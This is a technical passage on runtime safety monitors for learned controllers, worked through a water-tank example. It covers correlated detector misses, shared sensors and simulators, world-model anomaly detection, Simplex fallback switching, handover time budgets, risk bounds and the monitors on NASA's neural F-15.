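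Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated one of these subtler problems with a simulated self-driving car. A neural network controlled the car, and a conventional program monitored it and could brake to prevent a crash. The monitor had its own laser-ranging sensor and shared neither code nor sensor data with the network. The team tested the network at five stages of training, using 2,400 scenarios at each stage.

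In ordinary traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the crashes that the controller would have caused at the second stage of training, but only 57% at the fifth. The monitor had not changed, but the controller had learned to avoid many crashes by itself, and the remaining ones were harder for the monitor to prevent.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth-stage controller alone crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the second-stage one. With the monitor switched on, it crashed 18% more often. The car was still very unsafe at the end of training. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen and do not claim that it is common. They conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every retraining.

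Retraining could affect the tank's two alarms in a similar way. If it eliminated the five bad responses to burst mains in the earlier example, the residual would miss only the five bad commands in familiar states. The novelty detector misses those too, so it would no longer detect any failure the residual misses.

### Measuring joint misses

The direct way to measure joint misses is to run both detectors during the same fault trials and count how often neither raises an alarm. This takes many more trials than testing one detector. If both alarms miss the same 5.5% of failures, 29 trials still have a 19% chance of containing no joint miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no joint miss.

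Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the level of reliability life-critical software requires.

A simple measure is the observed joint miss rate divided by the rate expected if the misses were independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this ratio is 5.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and check software, recommends reporting this kind of ratio separately for each class of fault, with confidence intervals, because a checker may be independent of the model that wrote the program for one class but not for another. In the tank, a single average would hide such a difference if the misses were nearly independent for pump faults but both detectors missed almost every bad command in a familiar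 state.

Engineers will rarely have enough trials to rule out a harmful correlation, so they can also look for its likely causes by disturbing whatever the two detectors share.

### Shared sensors

Suppose the level gauge and the demand meter send their readings through the same communications unit, which freezes. The controller and both detectors keep receiving a level of 3.000 m and a demand of 0.05 cubic metres per second, so the controller keeps sending a command of 0.5. Then a main bursts and the real demand rises to 0.12 cubic metres per second. The level falls by 84 mm a minute and reaches the lower limit in about 30 minutes. Neither alarm goes off, because the frozen readings still balance, which keeps the residual at zero, and the novelty detector still receives a normal demand.

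To test for such misses, engineers can freeze, shift, scale and delay each signal before it reaches the controller and both detectors. They should then do the same to signals that share a cable, power supply or communications unit, disturbing each group together. If they froze only the demand meter in this example, the residual would be −84 mm and the detectors would seem well protected. The common-cause miss appears only when both readings freeze.

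An alarm for missing noise would detect the frozen readings. A float switch wired directly to a low-level alarm would work even if the communications unit failed. If the gauge drifts upward by 10 mm a day, the controller gradually lowers the real level to keep the reading at 3 m, and the tank reaches its lower limit after 250 days without either detector raising an alarm. A second gauge of a different type would reveal the drift, whereas two identical gauges might drift together.

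### A shared simulator

If engineers use the same simulator to train the controller and to predict the plant, an error in the simulator can cause errors in both the controller and the forecast check. Suppose that in the simulator, demand always drops from 0.08 to 0.04 at 19:00. The controller has learned to let the tank level fall in the early evening, and at 18:30 it is sending 0.5 with the level at 3 m. The forecast check uses the same demand pattern, so it predicts that the level will fall to 1.92 m by 19:00 and then rise.

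One hot evening, demand stays at 0.08 and the controller keeps sending 0.5. The level keeps falling at 36 mm a minute and reaches the lower limit at about 19:39. The forecast check raises no alarm because it uses a forecast in which demand has dropped by 19:00. The plant residual is zero because the metered demand explains the fall, and the novelty detector raises no alarm because a demand of 0.08 is within the training range.

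To find such errors, engineers can change one assumption at a time in a copy of the simulator and use that copy as the test plant. They might delay the evening drop by an hour, flatten the pump curve or add a delay to the valves. They must leave the controller, plant model and forecast unchanged. Testing on the original simulator would hide the errors. BATADAL hid model error in a similar way by giving every entrant the hydraulic model that had produced the readings.

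One remedy is a second forecast that assumes the metered demand stays constant. With a 30-minute horizon, it would raise an alarm at about 19:09 on the hot evening, with half an hour left to respond. On an ordinary evening it would not raise an alarm, because demand would drop before the tank came within 30 minutes of its limit.

### Shared calibration data

Both detectors can miss the same fault if engineers build them from the same records and the fault is already present in those records. If the pump had already lost 20% of its flow before the "healthy" log began, a plant model fitted to that log would hide the loss. The log would also show commands near 0.625 at a demand of 0.05, so even a novelty detector that monitors demand, level and command together would treat them as normal. A grey-box residual would also miss the loss if its pump curve were fitted to the same log.

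Engineers can test whether the two detectors fail together by adding a period of simulated pump wear to a copy of the log and rebuilding both detectors from it. If neither detector can find the wear any more, both would also miss a real fault that was in the log when they were built.

Engineers can fix this by calibrating at least one detector from another source. In this example, a mass balance that uses the pump's rated flow would give a residual of −15 mm. If the rated flow is too uncertain, engineers can measure the real flow with a temporary meter. Calibrating the two detectors on different months helps only if the fault is absent from at least one of those months.

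### A shared untested range

The plant residual and the novelty detector may both become less useful in untested conditions. After a main bursts, demand of 0.12 triggers the novelty alarm immediately. If the pump then fails, that alarm is already on, so it gives no further warning.

The residual should reveal the pump fault, but it may not if engineers have allowed for a 20% model error at full speed because they never calibrated the pump there. With that allowance, the threshold for a single reading is 32.5 mm. A pump that loses 20% of its flow produces a residual of only −24 mm, so the monitor will probably miss the fault.

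Creating faults during a real emergency would be reckless, but engineers can imitate an untested range by building both detectors only from data with demand below 0.06. They can then run pump-fault trials between 0.06 and 0.08, where they already know how the plant behaves. If both detectors get worse in these trials, they will probably also get worse above 0.08. The best remedy is still to calibrate the pump at full speed on a quiet day.

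### Monitoring a controller with its own world model

Some learned controllers are trained with a plant model on the same data. For example, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3 trains a policy together with a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept the world model to monitor the policy.

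At every step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations, with the policy choosing an action for each imagined state. Once those 16 steps have passed in reality, the monitor computes the average error,

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a predicted observation and $x$ the real one. It does the same for the reward. The result is a learned-model residual over several steps.

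In the first test, a simulated two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps, and the smoothed error never rose above about 2. Then gravity increased by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to stand up, and the error rose with each fall.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm held a ball at a target. Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate an actuator fault, so the joint turned further for the same command. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the largest mismatch was in the elbow's speed. But the error had peaked higher, at about 1.5, while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the gear fault would therefore have raised a false alarm during normal work.

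They also flew a 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square. In simulation, a sudden force raised the error from below 0.25 to above 0.5. In the real flight, they hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, and the error again peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level. Even before the blow, the real errors were larger and less steady than in simulation. Predictions of vertical speed stayed wrong throughout, probably because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The world model had carried over the simulator's error, and comparing its predictions with real measurements revealed this.

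Domberg and Schildbach couldn't tell some other changes from noise using the average error, but individual measurements often showed an effect, so monitoring them separately might detect more of these changes. The paper describes single runs and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

The method assumes that the same situations are new to both the policy and the world model, because both were trained on the same data. A large prediction error then suggests that the policy may also be unreliable. In a test with a simulated spacecraft, an outside force pushed the craft so far off course that it vanished from the world model's predicted images. Such prediction failures are useful for detecting novelty. But a world model trained on broader data might predict such a situation well and trigger no alarm, even though the policy's training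 data included nothing like it.

The monitor works only if the world model fails where the policy fails, so it relies on their failures coinciding rather than being independent. This is an assumption and may not hold. The monitor raises a false alarm when the policy acts well where the world model predicts badly, and it misses a failure when the policy acts badly where the world model predicts well.

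The tank's bad command in a familiar state would cause such a miss. The world model has thousands of examples of a 0.3 command at a demand of 0.06, so it correctly predicts that the level will fall by 36 mm a minute. The reward error wouldn't reveal the failure either if training weighted electricity savings too heavily, because the bad command would earn the high reward that the world model predicts. Adding this monitor to a plant residual and a novelty detector would therefore give the tank a third alarm that misses the same failure.

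## Reading the alarms and handing over control

The plant-residual and novelty alarms can each be on or off, giving four combinations. The forecast check, which runs the plant model forward under the controller's commands, helps decide how to respond to each combination. In the table, the fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over after an alarm.

| Residual alarm | Novelty alarm | Likely meaning | If the forecast is safe | If the forecast crosses a limit |
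|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The plant follows its model in familiar conditions, but the controller may still be wrong | Keep the learned controller and measure its performance | Hand over to the fallback controller |
| On | Off | The plant or a sensor has changed | Find the fault, correct the model and repeat the forecast | Hand over to a fallback that tolerates the fault, or to an operator |
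| Off | On | Conditions are new, but the plant still follows its model | Keep the learned controller and repeat the forecast at every reading | Hand over to the fallback controller |
| On | On | A serious fault, or a healthy plant outside the calibrated range | Call an operator, because the forecast may be wrong | Hand over at once and call an operator |

If only the novelty alarm is on, the model still predicts the plant correctly, so the forecast is a good basis for deciding whether to hand over control. After the burst main, for example, the network can stay in control as long as it runs the pump at full speed.

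A residual alarm makes the forecast less reliable, because the residual and the forecast come from the same model. Engineers should correct the model before they trust a safe forecast, and sometimes they can do this without knowing what caused the residual. For example, if both alarms are on after the burst, the −18 mm residual could mean that the pump is worn, or that it is healthy but running outside its calibrated range. In either case, subtracting the missing 15 litres per second from the model corrects the forecast. If the cause were a bad sensor, the corrected forecast would be wrong.

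The controller can behave badly without triggering either alarm or endangering the tank. At a demand of 0.05, a network that switches the pump between 0.2 and 0.8 every minute moves the level up and down by only 36 mm. The residual is zero, demand and level are normal, and the forecast stays far from the limit, but the pump wears out early. Counting large changes in the command would reveal the problem.

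### Finding the faulty part

Fault isolation means finding which part has failed. It works best with several residuals that are each insensitive to a different fault. Adding a flow meter at the pump's outlet makes three such residuals possible. The table gives their values when the pump runs at half speed and the real demand is 0.05, and it adds the case of a faulty demand meter.

| Fault | Mass balance with commanded flow | Mass balance with metered flow | Metered minus commanded flow |
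|---|---|---|---|
| Pump loses 20% of its flow | −12 mm | 0 | −10 litres per second |
| Leak of 10 litres per second | −12 mm | −12 mm | 0 |
| Demand meter reads 20% too low | −12 mm | −12 mm | 0 |

The metered mass balance doesn't respond to the pump loss and the flow comparison doesn't respond to the leak, so together they distinguish the two faults. But a leak and a bad demand meter give the same pattern. The operator could tell these apart by closing the tank's outlet for a few minutes. The demand meter would then correctly read zero, while a leak from the tank itself would keep lowering the level.

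Isolation often produces a list of possible faults. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a battery, a switch and a lamp. If the switch is supposed to be open and the lamp is dark, there are five possible explanations, including that nothing is wrong.

A residual below its threshold doesn't rule out a fault either. Suppose a leak of 1.7 litres per second lowers the tank's level by 2 mm a minute. Over ten minutes, the mass balance residuals for metered flow and commanded flow both reach −20 mm. The metered-flow residual exceeds its threshold of 14.5 mm in magnitude and raises an alarm. The commanded-flow residual raises none, because the pump's flow is known only to within 5% and the threshold is therefore 38.5 mm. An operator who took the missing alarm to mean a residual of zero would wrongly rule out the leak.

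### The Simplex arrangement

In a Simplex arrangement, a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a trusted one when the plant gets too close to danger. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, traces the idea to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and explains that it appeals to engineers using learned controllers because they can verify the fallback and the switching rule, which are both much smaller, instead of the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

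The fallback can be simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the one in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and then pulls up. For the tank, the fallback could be the engineer's rule from earlier, $u = 10d + 0.5(3 - y)$, with the command limited to the range 0 to 1.

The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the plant stays within its limits forever after the safety controller takes over in that state. With a healthy pump and a demand of up to 0.1, every level above 0.5 m is recoverable. At a demand of 0.12, no level is recoverable, because the tank loses 24 mm a minute even at full pumping.

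The definition becomes useful again if the emergency lasts a limited time. For example, if a repair crew needs an hour to close the broken main, the fallback can keep the tank above its limit from any starting level above 0.5 + 60 × 0.024 = 1.94 m.

The monitor has to switch slightly earlier than that. One common check is to predict what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the network has stopped the pump, another minute uses up 144 mm of margin, so with an hour left the monitor has to switch at about 2.06 m.

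Al-Eryani credits Phan and colleagues with extending Simplex to neural controllers in 2020. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues allowed the fallback to be a neural network too. They replaced advance verification of the fallback with runtime checks and proved the arrangement safe. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions among simulated F-16s even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands. A version for the tank could simulate each new command followed by a complete fallback plan. If the result were safe, it would carry out the command and store the plan. Otherwise it would follow the last stored plan.

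Some plants need more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) allows switches between several trusted controllers, because each can recover the plant from different states. Its calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. Engineers should plan for the worst case, which was more than 100 times the average.

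### When the fallback is also in doubt

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. But a residual alarm suggests that the plant itself has changed, and engineers usually design the fallback for the same plant model that has just failed.

The tank's fallback controller works under some faults. If the pump has lost 20% of its flow and demand is 0.05, the level settles at 2.75 m instead of 3 m. If demand exceeds 0.08, the worn pump can't match it, and the tank empties under any controller. A frozen level gauge is worse, because the fallback uses the same gauge as the network and can't correct a fall in the real level.

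NASA measured a similar effect in flight on a modified F-15. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which a fixed controller lost most of its safety margin as engineers made the aircraft progressively less stable. At the mildest setting reported, the pitch control loop's gain could have fallen by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 7% at the most severe.

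One remedy is to design the fallback with wider margins. If engineers replace $10d$ with $12.5d$ in the tank's rule, a pump that has lost 20% of its flow holds the level at 3 m. With a healthy pump and a demand of 0.05, the level settles at 3.25 m, which is harmless if the tank has room.

Nyberg and Frisk describe replacing a bad sensor's reading with an estimate. The tank's fallback could estimate the level from the last trusted reading and the mass balance. If the pump's flow is uncertain by 5%, the estimate at half speed could be off by 18 cm after one hour and 72 cm after four. That gives operators time to measure the level by hand, but they couldn't run the tank this way for days.

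If no fallback tolerates the fault, an operator has to take over or shut the plant down. An operator can take actions that the controller can't, such as starting a spare pump or asking large customers to use less water. Shutdown works only if the plant is safe when it stops. Stopping the tank's pump at a demand of 0.05 would bring the level to its lower limit in 42 minutes, so the operator would also have to close the outlet, which would cut off the customers.

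### A time budget for the stopped pump

If the network stops the pump after the main bursts, the tank reaches its lower limit in about 17 minutes. The table shows how the level falls before the handover is complete, assuming the pump delivers nothing until then.

| Step | Time needed | Total time | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the unsafe forecast on three readings | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.57 m |
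| Have an operator confirm it | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.85 m |
| Switch controllers and bring the pump up to speed | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.56 m |

This uses 10 of the 17 minutes, which is too long if the crew closes the broken main an hour after the burst. The level keeps falling at 24 mm a minute after the fallback takes over and reaches the limit 44 minutes later, six minutes before the main is closed. To prevent this, the handover has to be complete within nine minutes, not 17.

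The confirmation is the easiest step to move. If the monitor switches to the fallback first and the operator confirms afterwards, the handover takes five minutes and the tank lasts about 79 minutes from the burst. A false alarm would then do little harm, because the fallback can hold a healthy tank at 3 m and the operator loses only some of the network's energy savings.

Waiting for more readings reduces false alarms but uses up margin, as any other delay does, a trade-off that Al-Eryani also describes. Here, the water level drops 14 cm with each extra reading. If the pump has also lost 20% of its flow, even an immediate handover leaves only 52 minutes, and the operator has to reduce demand or find another pump.

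*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down the threshold, response, deadline and responsible authority for every condition a monitor checks. In this case, the monitor would have authority to start the fallback after three unsafe forecasts, and the handover would be complete five minutes after the burst. Only the operator could return control to the network.

In a test of robot controllers, *RESCUE* (2026) compared the time of each alarm with an estimate of the last moment when an intervention could still help. In one setting, each monitor's alarm came too late in more than half of the runs where both times existed. The chance to intervene often ended early in these runs, so late alarms don't necessarily mean that the monitors were slow.

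### Switching back and forth

If the monitor returns control as soon as the alarm clears, the two controllers may keep replacing each other. Suppose demand is 0.06, the network wrongly sends 0.3, and the forecast check uses a 30-minute horizon. The alarm starts when the level falls below 1.58 m. One minute of full pumping raises the level by 48 mm, which is enough to clear the alarm. The network then takes over again, the level falls by 36 mm a minute, and the alarm returns within a minute or two, so the pump keeps changing speed while the tank stays barely half full.

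Engineers can prevent this rapid switching by requiring a higher tank level, such as 2.8 m, before control returns to the network. The fallback then needs about 35 minutes to refill the tank, but the network still makes the same bad decision and drains it again in another 34 minutes. After a second handover in one day, the monitor should therefore keep the fallback in control until an engineer has found the reason. Frequent handovers can reveal a shrinking safety margin before any single event is serious.

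### Bounding the remaining risk

A monitor sometimes misses a failure, responds too late or raises a false alarm. Al-Eryani reports that Kaczmarek (2026) treats a monitor as an imperfect sensor, measures its miss rate, false-alarm rate and range of delays, and derives an upper bound on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

A rough version for the tank shows how these quantities combine. Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous commands expected in a year, $p$ the chance that the monitor misses one, and $q$ the chance that a detected one leads to a handover that comes too late. Let $\alpha$ be the number of false alarms a year and $s$ the chance that an unnecessary handover causes a failure. If every handover in time succeeds, the probability of at least one failure in a year is at most

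$$\lambda\,[\,p + (1-p)\,q\,] + \alpha s.$$

The bound is 0.30 for a system with two dangerous commands and 12 false alarms a year, a 5% miss rate, 10% late handovers and a one-in-1,000 risk per unnecessary handover. Halving the miss rate lowers the bound to 0.26, and halving the share of late handovers lowers it to 0.21. In this example, a faster response helps more than a more sensitive detector.

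The bound is only as reliable as the measured rates, which may change in operation. In *RESCUE*, one monitor had a target of 5% false alarms on validation data but averaged 26.5% in the test.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this kind of change in its bound on the chance of a missed fault:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \text{TV}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $N$ is the number of examples used for calibration. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the situations in operation differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 19 examples the middle term is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. More examples from the old conditions don't reduce TV, so if retraining the network changes the situations in which faults occur and TV rises to 0.2, the bound is at least 20%.

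### NASA's neural F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a neural controller with a monitor and a fallback on the same modified F-15. The network added corrections to the aircraft's control commands and kept learning in flight to compensate for damage. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* how engineers imitated damage by freezing one of the two stabilators (movable tail surfaces) or by changing how the small wings near the nose responded.

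The network's computer had no backup. The team worried most about a hardover, in which a fault rapidly drives a command to one side and keeps it there. They put safety monitors in the main flight computers, which had four redundant channels and could return the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues report that the first monitor disengaged the network when a measurement left its permitted range, for example if the nose pointed more than 12 degrees above the oncoming air. This was too late for a hardover. In one test, apparently on the simulator, the monitor switched at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll test, the monitor never switched because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, but the team still considered the aircraft's response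 unacceptable.

The *floating limiter*, added next, checks the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. It places a window around the command and moves the window slowly to follow it. Inside the window, the command can change at full speed. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. After 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, control returns to the conventional laws. A command outside a wider fixed range ends the network's control immediately. In the pitch test, the floating limiter reduced the peak from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

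To check the limiter, the team simulated hardovers at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. In a few cases the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as it started. This usually happened with the most severe simulated damage, when the network presumably had the most to correct. The problem disappeared when the simulation used recorded inputs from a human pilot, who could compensate for some of the damage.

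The team had also tried to use a physical model of the forces on the airframe as an onboard monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would have been too inaccurate anyway, because they had to keep adjusting its limits after flights. They used the model on the ground instead, to choose safe manoeuvres and monitor the flights from the control room.

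Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that after a simulated stabilator failure, the network generally improved the pitch response but tended to make the aircraft oscillate in roll. One pilot rated precise roll control at 7 in two of the three failure cases, on a scale where good handling scores below 4. The network could have corrected the oscillation by changing one of its weights, but its learning rule ignored errors below a cutoff, and the roll errors stayed below it even while the pilot was struggling with the oscillation.
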